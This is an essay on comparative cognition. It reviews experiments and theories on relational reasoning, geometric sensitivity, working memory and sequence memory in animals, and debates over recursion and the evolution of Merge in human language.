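Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson gave the task with pairs to 29 baboons that had no training with symbols. *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons (Papio papio) in Two-by-Two-Item Analogy Problems* (2011) reports that six learned it, and five of the six could then do it with new shapes. They succeeded even when the wrong pair contained one of the shapes from the sample, which would have misled an animal that was matching shapes. They could still do the task a year later. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, by Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), reports the first success by a monkey from the Americas, one of five capuchins.

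These results show that symbols aren't necessary for passing the test, but they don't resolve the objection about variety. In their commentary on Penn and colleagues, Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie had argued that variety doesn't help when there are only two items. Penn and colleagues replied that it does, since the entropy of a pair is 0 if the items match and 1 if they differ. Distinguishing the two explanations required a sample for which they predict different choices.

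Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, found a way to do this with four shapes at a time. They tested eight people and eight baboons, all of whom had passed the task with pairs. The choices were always four identical shapes or four different ones, but some samples were mixed. The sample AAAB, for instance, has an entropy of 0.81, which is closer to that of four identical shapes (0) than four different ones (2), so a baboon matching variety should choose the identical shapes. Rewards on these mixed trials didn't depend on the choice, so the animals could not learn which answer the researchers wanted.

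| Sample | Entropy (bits) | Closer in variety to | Usual choice of baboons and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 0 | Four identical | Four identical |
| AAAB | 0.81 | Four identical | Four different |
| AABB | 1 | Neither | Four different |
| AABC | 1.5 | Four different | Four different |
| ABCD | 2 | Four different | Four different |

Baboons and people behaved almost identically (correlation 0.998). When the odd shape came at one end of the row, as in AAAB or BAAA, both species chose at chance. Rows with the odd shape in the middle pushed the average towards "different".

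Flemming and colleagues conclude that baboons have abstract categories of same and different. The experiment rules out the simplest version of the variety explanation for these baboons. It also undermines one of the contrasts in *Darwin's mistake*, that people distinguish sharply between no variety and any variety, whereas animals judge variety on a sliding scale.

A baboon could still make all the choices in the table by following the rule "any variety at all counts as different". In their 2008 reply, Penn and colleagues had already said that a cut-off of this kind would not be evidence of reasoning about roles. They argue that "same" and "different" are symmetrical relations. If A is the same as B, then B is the same as A, so the animal has no roles to tell apart. In most analogies the roles are unequal, as they are between duck and duckling. This objection applies to any version of the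 matching task, however well the animals do.

### Missing experience

Wasserman objected to inferring from animals' failures that they lack the capacity to reason about relations. He pointed out that newborn humans, like newly hatched pigeons, move clumsily, can't speak and show no sign of such reasoning. Children become able to reason about relations as they grow up, but nobody knows which of their experiences are necessary. If animals lack those experiences, their failures as adults may be due as much to their upbringing as to their brains.

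An experiment with two hooded crows in Moscow gave him some support. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, which Wasserman co-wrote, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) first taught the birds to match identical things by choosing the card with the same colour, shape or number of items as a sample card. The crows had never seen a relational problem. On each trial a tray held the sample card between two cups covered by other cards, and the crow uncovered one of the cups to look for mealworms. A screen hid the experimenter and the bird from each other, so the crow could not pick up unintended hints.

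The crows then began the relational problems, with pairs that were the same or different in size, shape or colour. These problems made up a quarter of the trials, and both cups in them contained mealworms, so the crows got a reward whatever they chose. In the first sessions with each of the three properties, one crow chose the relational match on 27 of 36 trials and the other on 29. A crow that was guessing would get 27 or more right in about one of every 500 sets of 36 trials. Over all the sessions, the two crows scored about 69% and 75%, and they did not improve significantly with practice.

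Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues, in *Analogical reasoning in amazons*, report that amazon parrots also passed without training on relational problems. Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues, in *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?*, suggest that such success may depend critically on the kind of identity matching a bird has already practised. Wasserman had predicted much the same. The right preparation seems to bring out an ability that would otherwise go unseen.

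The crows could not have learned a rule about variety from rewards on the relational trials. They might still have extended the rule "choose the one that matches" from colour and number to variety, since matching the number of items already involves matching a quantity. Smirnova and colleagues warn that crows that pass the test may not process relations as people do.

Graeme Halford, Steven Phillips and William Wilson, in another commentary on Penn and colleagues, agreed that relations are central but traced the gap between human and animal minds to working memory. They argued that people can attach any item to any slot in a mental framework, and later detach it and attach something else. For example, a person who sees ten words appear in ten boxes can remember which word went in which box, then do it again with the words rearranged. They proposed a version of this test for animals, in which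 the animal watches someone hide food in the upper of two boxes. The experimenter then moves both boxes, and after a delay the animal has to choose one. It can't rely on the old location, so it has to remember that the food is in the box above the other.

Wasserman had also complained that Penn and colleagues named no result that would prove them wrong. They answered with a long list of experiments, several of which require the animal to recognise a role. In one, a dolphin learns to copy its trainer's actions with whatever objects are in the pool. The trainer then puts a ball in a basket. The dolphin has a small basket, a larger box, and a ball too big for either. To copy the relation, it must put the basket in the box, even though the trainer used a basket as the container. A dolphin that could do this reliably, with many different actions and objects, would be reasoning by analogy in Penn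 and colleagues' sense.

### Geometry

Geometry offers perhaps the clearest recent example of a boundary that moved. In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (2021), Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues asked people to find the odd one out among six four-sided figures. Five had the same shape, and the sixth had one corner moved. The study used 11 basic shapes, from squares to quite irregular figures. Each had four altered versions, according to *Humans Share an Exceptional Sense of Geometry*, an account from CEA, an institute that took part.

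The corner always moved by the same amount, so a viewer who judged only by overall appearance should have found a square about as hard as an irregular figure. People found the regular shapes easier. Baboons did the task but didn't show this effect, and neural networks built to recognise objects didn't behave like people either. The researchers suggested that sensitivity to regularity might be unique to humans.

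Four years later, crows showed the effect. In *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) trained two carrion crows to peck the odd one out among six images, such as a crescent among stars. None of the training problems required telling one four-sided figure from another. When such problems first appeared, the crows found the odd one out on 48% and 57% of the first 60 trials, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Over several hundred trials with each shape, they did better on the more regular ones. They had this advantage from the early trials, so they probably hadn't learned it during the test.

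Mathias Sablé-Meyer, who led the work with baboons, pointed out in NHPR's *A crow's math skills include geometry* (2025) that baboons are much more closely related to us than crows are, and that they had much more training. If the crows have the ability and the baboons don't, it can't have arisen only once, in the lineage leading to humans.

But the crows had an easier test in one respect. Schmidbauer and colleagues moved the corner by 75% of the average distance between corners, compared with 33% in the baboon test, which made the intruder much easier to spot. The crows also had to stay above 75% correct for five sessions in a row before moving on, while the baboons only had to reach 80%, with no such requirement. Swapping the figures might improve the baboons' results and make the crows fail. Noticing that two sides are parallel also doesn't require the sort of reasoning that Penn and colleagues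 have in mind, since anyone can see it directly. The crows' results do refute the specific proposal that only humans are sensitive to geometric regularity.

### Weighing evidence

Chimpanzees have done well on a task that looks more like reasoning. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, a 2025 paper in Science, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees a clue about where to find food and then a second clue that pointed somewhere else. The chimpanzees tended to change their minds if the second clue was stronger than the first, and to stick with their choice if it was weaker. This required comparing how well the two clues supported different conclusions.

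That sounds like a relation between relations. A sceptic could reply that a chimpanzee only needs to feel some degree of confidence about each location and follow the stronger feeling. This is the earlier objection about variety, with confidence in place of variety. The researchers interpret their results as showing that chimpanzees represent and weigh the evidence itself. If they are right, it is harder to argue that animals respond only to what they perceive, but weighing clues about food still falls far short of the open-ended use of roles that Penn and colleagues describe.

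### What success and failure can show

An animal that succeeds after thousands of trials may have learned something other than what the researchers wanted to test. This can happen even in ordinary matching, where the animal only has to choose the shape identical to the sample. Two shapes can appear in just four arrangements, and *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* explains that an animal can memorise which side to choose for each. Tests with new shapes rule this out, so the five baboons that could handle new pairs matter more than the sixth.

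Needing long training doesn't show that an animal lacks the ability, either. In a study by Flemming and colleagues, baboons needed about 400 trials to learn the task with four shapes, and people needed about 35. But a baboon had to do well in two blocks of 100 trials, so it couldn't have finished in fewer than 200, while a person had to do well in two blocks of only 12. The people had also spent their lives sorting and naming things.

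Failure is even harder to interpret. Of the 29 baboons that Fagot and Thompson tested, 23 never learned the task with pairs. An experimenter who tested only three of them, chosen at random, would have had about an even chance of seeing all three fail, and might well have concluded that baboons can't do it. Many older studies of animal reasoning tested no more than three or four individuals. Flemming and colleagues note that up to 20% of people relied mainly on variety in a similar task, and nobody infers that those people can't understand analogies.

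In many of these experiments, an animal could also fail because the task demands too much attention or memory, rather than because it can't reason about relations. Reboul, Claidière and colleagues (2025), in *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*, show how hard it can be to tell why an animal fails. Their baboons had to match by shape or by colour, depending on a symbol. In three experiments, they gave no sign of applying the rule to combinations they hadn't memorised. In a fourth, which tested how well they relearned the task, they did better if the rule stayed the same. The explanations the researchers considered for the failures included rote memorisation and the possibility that the baboons had the ability but needed more training to use it on new combinations.

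A failure is stronger evidence of a limit if the animal has shown that it can do everything else the task requires. Povinelli tested whether chimpanzees understand weight with two balls that looked identical, one heavy and one light. The chimpanzees learned to sort them by lifting them. They also saw that some balls knocked an apple loose when they rolled down a ramp and others did not. Penn and colleagues report that when the chimpanzees had to choose a ball to free the apple, they picked the heavy one no more often than chance, although they could still sort the balls correctly. This is better evidence of a real limit than a failure on an unfamiliar task with abstract shapes, though it doesn't prove that no chimpanzee could learn it.

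### Whether one missing trait explains the gap

Laland and Seed found no uniquely human trait that explains our performance by itself. They add that, as far as they know, later research has shown that every scientific claim to have isolated what is unique about human cognition was exaggerated. The finding about crows' geometry, which came four years after their review, is another example.

Their conclusion is less opposed to *Darwin's mistake* than it sounds, because Penn and colleagues never claimed that relational reasoning was sufficient. They call it necessary for the full development of language, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds, but accept that each of these also needed changes of its own. The two sides disagree about whether animals lack relational reasoning or only have less of it.

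Marc Tomlinson and Bradley Love's computer model BRIDGES, described in another of the commentaries, makes the second possibility easier to imagine. It stores examples and compares each new scene with them. At first it relies on features such as colour. If relations predict rewards better, it gradually shifts its attention towards them, though rarely all the way. This shift allowed it to reproduce how pigeons learn to tell same from different and how infants learn simple patterns of syllables. On this view, animals and people are on a continuum. Human adults shift their attention faster and more completely, and can attend to more kinds of relation.

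The model doesn't need a separate system for roles, but its successes are with simple relations, and its designers grant that animals may fail at complex ones. Penn and colleagues predicted such a failure on Raven's matrices, a well-known intelligence test in which you work out which figure completes a grid. They predicted that some animals might solve problems with one relation, but that none would solve the harder ones, which require combining two or more.

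The baboons and crows that passed the matching task only needed to track whether things were the same or different, so their success doesn't count against that prediction. But it means that the ability to respond to simple relations either is far older than humans or evolved more than once. If there was a threshold in relational reasoning, it came later, between handling one relation and combining several.

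## Larger memory and processing capacity

To combine several relations, you have to keep them all in mind at once. An animal that can handle one relation but not two might therefore lack only the memory to hold both. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi generalised this idea in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They propose that people can process more information than other animals, whatever the subject, and that this one difference in amount produced many apparent differences in kind.

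Cantlon and Piantadosi were arguing against what Piantadosi calls "silver bullet" theories, in which a single cognitive change, such as better social reasoning, made humans different. They reviewed earlier research on simple tasks and found that people did better on virtually all of them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*. For instance, children learn to recognise and remember images much faster than other primates, and people can use more symbols and keep track of more social relationships. Greater capacity would explain all these advantages. Cantlon concludes that Darwin was right that the difference is one of degree, but that in cognition such differences lead to differences in kind, which Adler would have called superficial.

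An advantage on nearly every task could have other general causes, though, such as the language and teaching that people bring to an experiment.

### How capacity could turn into kind

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the theory with the pattern ABAB, which an animal can recognise only if it remembers at least four items. Suppose an animal hears a series of notes and remembers only the last three. It can't tell ABAB from BBAB, because both end in BAB. Practice won't help, because the animal has forgotten the note that distinguishes them. If it could remember one more note, it could learn the difference, and an observer might think it had acquired a new faculty.

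According to Carnegie Mellon University, Cantlon and Piantadosi also show mathematically that a slightly larger memory can make a creature much more capable. In a simple example that is not theirs, a mind that can hold *n* symbols in order, each drawn from a set of ten, can represent 10ⁿ different strings, so room for one more symbol multiplies the number of strings by ten. The mind can also group the symbols in different ways, as "old map shop" can mean a shop for old maps or an old shop for maps.

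| Items held | Possible strings | Ways to bracket them in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 14 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 42 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 132 |

Each number in the last column comes from dividing the items into a left part and a right part, multiplying the number of ways to bracket the left part by the number of ways to bracket the right part, and adding up the results for every possible division. Four items can be divided as 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1, which gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.

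This table shows no threshold. Each extra item multiplies the number of strings by ten, whether you start from two items or six. An abrupt change appears only when a task requires a particular number of items, as ABAB does. Capacity could explain a sudden gain in breadth only if many useful tasks required about the same number of items.

The same multiplication also means that a larger memory takes much more experience to use. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) considers an animal with ten possible behaviours that searches by trial and error for the only sequence that brings a reward. The animal needs about 1,000 attempts on average if the sequence has three steps, and 10 billion if it has ten. Young wild chimpanzees take nearly four years to put together the five basic actions for cracking a nut. The number of situations an animal has to learn about also grows exponentially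 with the length of the event sequences it attends to. A short memory may therefore suit a short-lived animal well, and a long one may be worth having only if something else narrows the search, such as inborn guidance or a good teacher.

### Chimpanzees and students

The best-known evidence against a human advantage in memory came from Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Japan. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa tested his *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. They first taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared in scattered positions and were soon covered by white squares. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. A chimpanzee guessing at random would get the order right about once in 120 attempts.

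The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is too brief for a viewer to look around the screen. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter, but Ayumu did about equally well at all three durations. At 210 milliseconds he was right about 79% of the time, and none of the students came close. His mother, Ai, scored below the students' average.

But Ayumu had much more practice than the students. Each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials, after long experience with similar tasks, while each student did one session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) report in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising. In 2010, Cook and Wilson gave students training equivalent to his, and according to Laland and Seed, those students substantially outperformed him. Ayumu's performance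 is therefore poor evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people, though it does show that a chimpanzee can take in five items at a glance.

That is hard to reconcile with some estimates of chimpanzee memory. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, conclude that chimpanzees can hold two items, give or take one, compared with seven, give or take two, in adult humans. They place chimpanzees at the level of four- or five-year-old children. Read originally inferred the figure of two from differences in how chimpanzees crack nuts. The figure of seven is also questionable. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that people can hold about four items in the focus of attention, and attributes the higher figure to tricks for remembering more.

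Other researchers had chimpanzees search for food in a set of boxes and remember which ones they had already tried. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports that the best performers remembered at least four items and that one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. In Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Christoph Völter, one of the researchers, compares chimpanzees' performance to that of seven-year-old children. The best performers may not be typical, but no chimpanzee should remember seven boxes if the species' limit is three.

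A theory based on capacity needs a better estimate than this. In the table above, a mind that holds seven items can represent 100,000 times as many strings as one that holds two. But if apes and people can both hold about four, the number of items can't explain the gap between their minds.

### Memory for order

Some researchers argue that the important difference is in how humans remember, not how much. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, collected 108 experiments in which 14 species of birds and mammals learned to tell sequences apart, such as a red light followed by a green one and the same lights in reverse order. Rats can learn to distinguish two single stimuli in 10 to 50 trials but may need thousands for two sequences. Pigeons took 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85% accuracy on a task where people exceeded 95% within 25.

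Ghirlanda and colleagues explain these difficulties with *memory traces*. Each stimulus leaves a trace of strength *m*, which rises towards 1 while the stimulus is present and fades towards 0 when it has gone. The rate of change, *m*′, is:

*m*′ = *a*(1 − *m*) while the stimulus is present

*m*′ = −*bm* while it is absent

The constants *a* and *b* set how fast the trace grows and fades. The animal keeps one number for each stimulus and no record of the order. Suppose that one presentation takes a trace 80% of the way from its current value to 1, and that a trace fades by half while the other stimulus is present. Four sequences of two stimuli then leave these traces:

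| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| BA | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

The shorter the distance, the harder it should be to tell the two sequences apart. Animals do find AB hardest to distinguish from BB and easiest to distinguish from AA. If they stored the first and second stimulus in separate places in memory, those two discriminations would be equally easy, because AA and BB each differ from AB in one place. In the comparison with pigeons, people learned both discriminations at similar speeds.

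The theory also predicts that AB and BA will be harder to tell apart if the first stimulus lasts much longer than the second. Making the first stimulus eight times as long reduces the distance in the example from 0.57 to 0.42. In one experiment, pigeons were right about 50% of the time after about 7,000 trials with equal durations, but only about 25% of the time after about 9,000 trials with the longer first stimulus. Guessing would have been right 16% of the time.

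Across 68 sets of results, the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Ghirlanda and colleagues chose the growth and fading rates separately for each experiment, which makes a close fit less surprising. More impressively, the model predicted how zebra finches would respond to sequences they had not trained on. The finches treated BABA much like ABA and BBAA much like BAA, as if the first note were missing.

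None of the 108 experiments involved apes. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested four bonobos in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*. A screen turned blue or yellow for a second and then, after a brief pause, blue or yellow again. The bonobos got food for pressing one button if the two colours had appeared in a particular order, and another button otherwise. After an average of 2,370 trials, they were still close to chance. Five students learned the task in about 22 trials. One bonobo, Kanzi, averaged between 61% and 63% correct on each of the four sequences over the whole experiment, so he may have learned something, but he was never reliable.

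Lind and colleagues also tried to test the trace model directly by varying how long each of two pictures stayed on the screen. The picture shown longer should have left a stronger trace, making the bonobos more likely to choose it. Their choices did not vary systematically with duration, so the model remains untested in apes.

A bonobo might also fail because it has no reason to suspect that the order matters. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, designed a task in which the order had an obvious physical effect. An experimenter put food and a wad of paper towel, one after the other, into an upright tube that the participant could not see into. If the paper towel went in first, it blocked the tube and caught the food; otherwise the food fell through into a box and was lost. A chimpanzee could ask for the tube or take a less attractive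 reward from another box.

One chimpanzee, Masindi, passed after 324 trials, while two others completed at least 300 without passing. People also found the task easier when the order had a physical effect. Children were right 78% of the time when it did, and 52% when the same sequences only predicted whether a separate box would contain a reward. Without the physical effect, children did not catch up until they were 11. Reindl and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments exaggerated the gap between humans and other animals, but they agree that it is still large.

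This is a good reason not to conclude too much from flashing colours. But Masindi's success doesn't necessarily show memory for order, since she could have kept track of whether the tube was blocked and updated this as each object went in. The children's difficulties don't show that humans lack early sensitivity to sequences, either. *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* (2026) cites an experiment in which seven-month-old infants recognised a pattern such as XYX in syllables they had never heard. Children who fail the tube task may not realise what to watch for.

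### Neurons, whales and fossils

If human capacity grew, extra neurons are an obvious possible cause. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples. She estimates that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. She describes it as a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of that size. *Scaling the human niche* (2025), which uses her data, finds that the human cortex also has about as many neurons as expected for a mammal with that many in its whole brain.

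Total neuron count is a problematic measure of cognitive capacity because elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. Nearly all of these are in the cerebellum, however, and the elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours. Long-finned pilot whales are a harder case because one estimate gives them about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human number. That estimate came from a different counting method, which may have inflated it. Whales also have no hands, so we can infer little about how well they think from their lack of technology. But if the estimate is right, it is hard to accept the assumption in *Scaling the human niche* that cognitive capacity is proportional to the number of cortical neurons.

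The extra neurons may matter because of where they are. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps with planning and working memory, and Laland and Seed report that it makes up a larger share of the brain in humans than in chimpanzees. This could be either a special human adaptation or a by-product of brain size. *The grammar of mammalian brain capacity* (2016) points out that the parts of mammalian brains grow at predictable rates as the whole gets larger, and some grow faster than the rest. For example, if a part grows in proportion to brain size to the power 1.2, tripling the brain makes that part about 3.7 times as large (3^1.2), so its share of the brain rises by about a quarter without any special change.

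Researchers dispute whether the human prefrontal cortex is larger than such a rule predicts. Herculano-Houzel argues from her neuron counts that it isn't. Even if she is right, the denser connections that Laland and Seed report within the human prefrontal cortex could matter, since regions with the same number of neurons can be wired differently.

Brain size also predicts ability poorly in some individual cases. *Toward the quantification of cognition* (2020) argues that a huge increase in memory explains language, but acknowledges the objection that autistic people with larger brains often have language deficits. *Homo floresiensis* made stone tools with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. Defenders of the capacity explanation can reply that what matters is how much information a brain can handle, and that volume is only a rough measure of this. That is reasonable, but it means someone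 has to measure the information directly.

Püschel and colleagues reported in 2024 that fossils show most of the growth in hominin brains happening gradually within species, rather than in leaps from one species to the next. This fits the idea of a quantity that rose slowly until it crossed a threshold. But a new mechanism could also have appeared along the way without showing in the fossils, because skulls preserve very little of the brain's wiring.

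The timing of modern human behaviour is hard to explain by brain size alone. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) describes rapid growth in brain size between 600,000 and 150,000 years ago, with modern behaviour appearing only after a delay. It attributes that behaviour to a more sophisticated way of using memory, rather than to more memory or new parts of the brain.

Marks on ancient objects raise a similar difficulty. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) compares sequences of signs made by early hunter-gatherers in Central Europe with the first writing from Mesopotamia. The older sequences roughly matched the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of cuneiform, on a statistical measure of how much the signs could encode, but scored clearly below its later stages. Protocuneiform developed in a few centuries, far too quickly for evolution to have enlarged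 the brain much. So the amount of information in people's signs can grow a great deal while their brain capacity stays about the same.

### More of the same or a new mechanism

A new mechanism could have arrived together with a larger brain, so we can't tell from brain size alone whether the mechanism or the added capacity explains the gap between human and animal minds. A more useful question is what an animal could do with more of the same kind of memory.

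Longer-lasting traces would make the order in the example harder to recover. If the traces never faded, AB and BA would both leave traces of 0.8 and 0.8, and the order would be lost. More precise traces would help, and with perfect precision one could reconstruct the whole sequence from the two numbers. But the precision required rises steeply with length. AB and BB are 0.43 apart, while two seven-item sequences that differ only in the first item, followed by the same three As and three Bs, are only about 0.001 apart. Distinguishing them takes nearly 400 times the precision. A memory with a separate place for each item needs only five more places to go from two items to seven.

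Sequence-learning experiments could test this. An ape that remembers order as people do, but can hold fewer items, should learn any two-item sequence easily but start to fail when sequences exceed its limit. An ape that relies on memory traces should struggle even with two items, especially to tell apart two sequences that end in the same item, and its errors should depend on how long each item lasted. Experimenters could also give people a second task that uses up most of their working memory. If humans differ from apes only in capacity, people under this load should start to make the same errors as apes.

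The results with bonobos are somewhat better evidence for a difference in mechanism. Remembering two colours in order, each blue or yellow, takes 2 bits of information. Two of the bonobos learned to pick out, from four pictures, the one they had just seen, which also takes 2 bits. They seem to have had enough capacity to remember the colours, so something else must have made them fail. It could have been the lack of a memory for order or, as Reindl and colleagues suggest, a failure to realise that the two colours belonged together. Cantlon and Piantadosi could call either a limit on information capacity, but if every failure counts as one, no experiment could prove them wrong.

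It is also unclear what gives people their memory for order. Ghirlanda and colleagues consider whether language does, since a person can think "first blue, then yellow" and remember the words. But language also depends on order, since "killer whale" and "whale killer" mean different things. They suggest that language and memory for order may build on each other as a child grows up.

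## Language and recursive grammar

*The Faculty of Language* (Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch, 2002) made the influential proposal that language differs from animal signals in having recursion, the ability to put a structure inside another structure of the same kind. The sentence "The dog is asleep" can go inside "Mary thinks that the dog is asleep", which can itself go inside "John doubts that Mary thinks that the dog is asleep". You can always do this once more, so English has no longest sentence.

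Hauser and colleagues distinguished two senses of the language faculty. The broad one includes everything that lets a child master a language, such as perceiving speech and having concepts to talk about. They thought animals share much of this. Experiments found, for example, that chinchillas and macaques hear speech sounds in sharp categories, an ability researchers once believed only people had. The narrow faculty is only the system that builds sentences. Hauser and colleagues proposed that it consists of recursion alone, and that nothing else in the language faculty is unique to humans.

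"The Faculty of Language" (2002), by Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch, pointed out that a gap between living species could have evolved gradually, and it did not claim that recursion appeared suddenly. Chomsky later took a stronger position in *Why Only Us* (2016), written with the computational linguist Robert Berwick.

### Merge

Berwick and Chomsky reduce grammar to one operation, *Merge*, which takes two expressions and forms a set from them. Merging "the" and "book" gives {the, book}, and merging that with "bought" gives {bought, {the, book}}. Merge is recursive because it can take its own output as input. The sets have no order, so {the, book} is the same as {book, the}. On this theory, words are put in order only when a sentence is spoken or signed.

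The operation has two cases. *External Merge* joins two separate expressions, as above. *Internal Merge* joins an expression to a part of itself, which is how the theory handles questions. It turns {bought, {what}} into {what, {bought, {what}}}, and an English speaker pronounces only the first "what".

The argument for a sudden origin starts from the fact that a creature can form infinitely many expressions if it can reuse the output of Merge as input, but only finitely many if it can't. Berwick and Chomsky wrote that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield", and inferred that a small rewiring of the brain, perhaps from one mutation, produced Merge in a single step. According to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, supporters place this step between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, most likely around 80,000 years ago, when some human behaviour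 changed rapidly.

### Whether there could be half a Merge

Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, call this inference a fallacy. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries it out. An operation that is simple to define can require complicated machinery. Addition, for example, can be defined in one line, but an adding machine has many parts. It is also hard to imagine half of counting or half of walking on two legs, but nobody concludes that a single mutation produced either. Martins and Boeckx know of no case in which one mutation gave rise to a new behaviour.

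Martins and Boeckx also describe how Merge could have evolved in two steps. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the link between "dog" and "chased" is nested inside the link between "cat" and "escaped". In some Swiss German sentences, such links cross instead. Crossed links require a more powerful type of grammar and, Martins and Boeckx argue, more memory. External Merge, which allows nested links, might therefore have evolved first, and internal Merge, which allows crossed links, thousands of years later.

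In their reply, *All or nothing* (2019), Berwick and Chomsky agree that a simple operation need not have a simple evolutionary history, and deny having assumed otherwise. They object that external and internal Merge are both more complicated than plain Merge because each adds a condition. External Merge requires the two expressions to be separate, and internal Merge requires one to be part of the other. A species that began with either would therefore still have to reach plain Merge later, in one step. They also dispute that internal Merge is tied to crossing links, since a question as simple as "where are you going" needs internal Merge but has only nested links.

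Berwick and Chomsky seem right about this two-step story. Its claim about memory has also become harder to defend, because Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, found that adults learned crossed sequences more easily than matching nested ones. But their reply still assumes that the operation with the shortest definition probably evolved first. "Combine any two things" is a shorter rule than "combine a noun with a verb", yet the second might well have evolved first. *Survival of the wittiest (not friendliest)* (2026) proposes that grammar began this way, with sentences of just one noun and one verb. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019) argues that joining things in pairs, reusing the result and moving parts around are separable properties, which seem like a single property only because they share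 the name "Merge".

Intermediate steps are easy to describe if we count expressions. Suppose a creature knows ten words and can join any two, but can't reuse the result. It can make 45 pairs. If it can add a third word to a pair, it gets another 360 expressions (45 × 8), and adding a fourth gives 2,520 more. Each step adds a finite number of expressions and might be useful. No number of such steps gives infinitely many expressions, so strictly speaking Berwick and Chomsky are correct, but no human speaker produces infinitely many either. Speakers usually nest clauses in the middle of other clauses no more than two deep, because listeners soon lose track.

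Berwick and Chomsky can answer that memory limits us, not the grammatical rule, since someone with a pencil can work through a sentence that nobody could follow by ear. A pencil would not help a creature whose rule stopped at three words. This difference in mechanism is real, but it would have been almost impossible to notice in the conversation of people who had no writing.

### The odds of a single mutation

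Berwick and Chomsky had a second argument, that there was too little time for several mutations to spread. de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested it with standard population genetics. Suppose that people with a mutation have 1 + *s* times as many children as everyone else. The chance that one new copy eventually spreads to the whole population is then about

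1 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*))

Mutations with larger advantages spread more easily but are rarer. De Boer and colleagues assume that the share of helpful mutations with an advantage of at least *s* is e^(−30*s*).

| Advantage *s* | Chance of spreading to everyone | Share of helpful mutations at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 | 49% | about 1 in 10 trillion |

A mutation that doubles its carrier's number of children, an advantage of 1, is about five times as likely to spread as one with an advantage of 0.1, but about 500 billion times less likely to occur. When de Boer and colleagues simulated how a population might gain a total advantage of 1, it took several mutations, and nearly every run included at least one with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4.

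The figure of 30 is a guess based on a small set of virus data. The data suggested a value between 37 and 53, and de Boer and colleagues chose a lower one to avoid a bias against large mutations. Viruses may be a poor guide to human brains, but even if the true figure were 10, only one helpful mutation in about 22,000 would be large enough.

This refutes the argument from time, but the single-mutation hypothesis can still be defended in two ways. First, the mutation's advantage might have been modest. About one helpful mutation in twenty has an advantage of 0.1 or more, so an advantage of that size would not be remarkable. Second, the calculation assumes that each small mutation is beneficial on its own, which Berwick and Chomsky deny for parts of Merge. So one enormous leap is very improbable, but showing that there were useful smaller steps requires other evidence.

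### When grammar starts to pay

Grammar could also have appeared suddenly because it offered no advantage until people had enough to talk about. In *Language's place in nature*, Stumpf gives the example of lions and zebras that either run or sleep. The four possible events take four words to describe, whether each event has its own word or grammar combines two nouns with two verbs. Naming every pairing of 3 objects and 3 actions takes 9 words without grammar and 6 with it. With 10 of each, it takes 100 words without grammar and 20 with it.

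Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen (2000), in *The evolution of syntactic communication*, turned this into a model. People are born knowing no words and learn them from one another. If a person has *b* chances to learn a word in a lifetime, remembers it with probability *q* each time, and a particular word makes up a fraction *φ* of what people say, then each person who knows the word passes it on to

*R* = *bqφ*

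others. This works like the factor *k* in a chain reaction. If *R* is below 1, the word dies out. Above 1, it settles at a level where a fraction 1 − 1/*R* of people know it. The community can therefore keep at most *bq* words in use, however many things there are to name.

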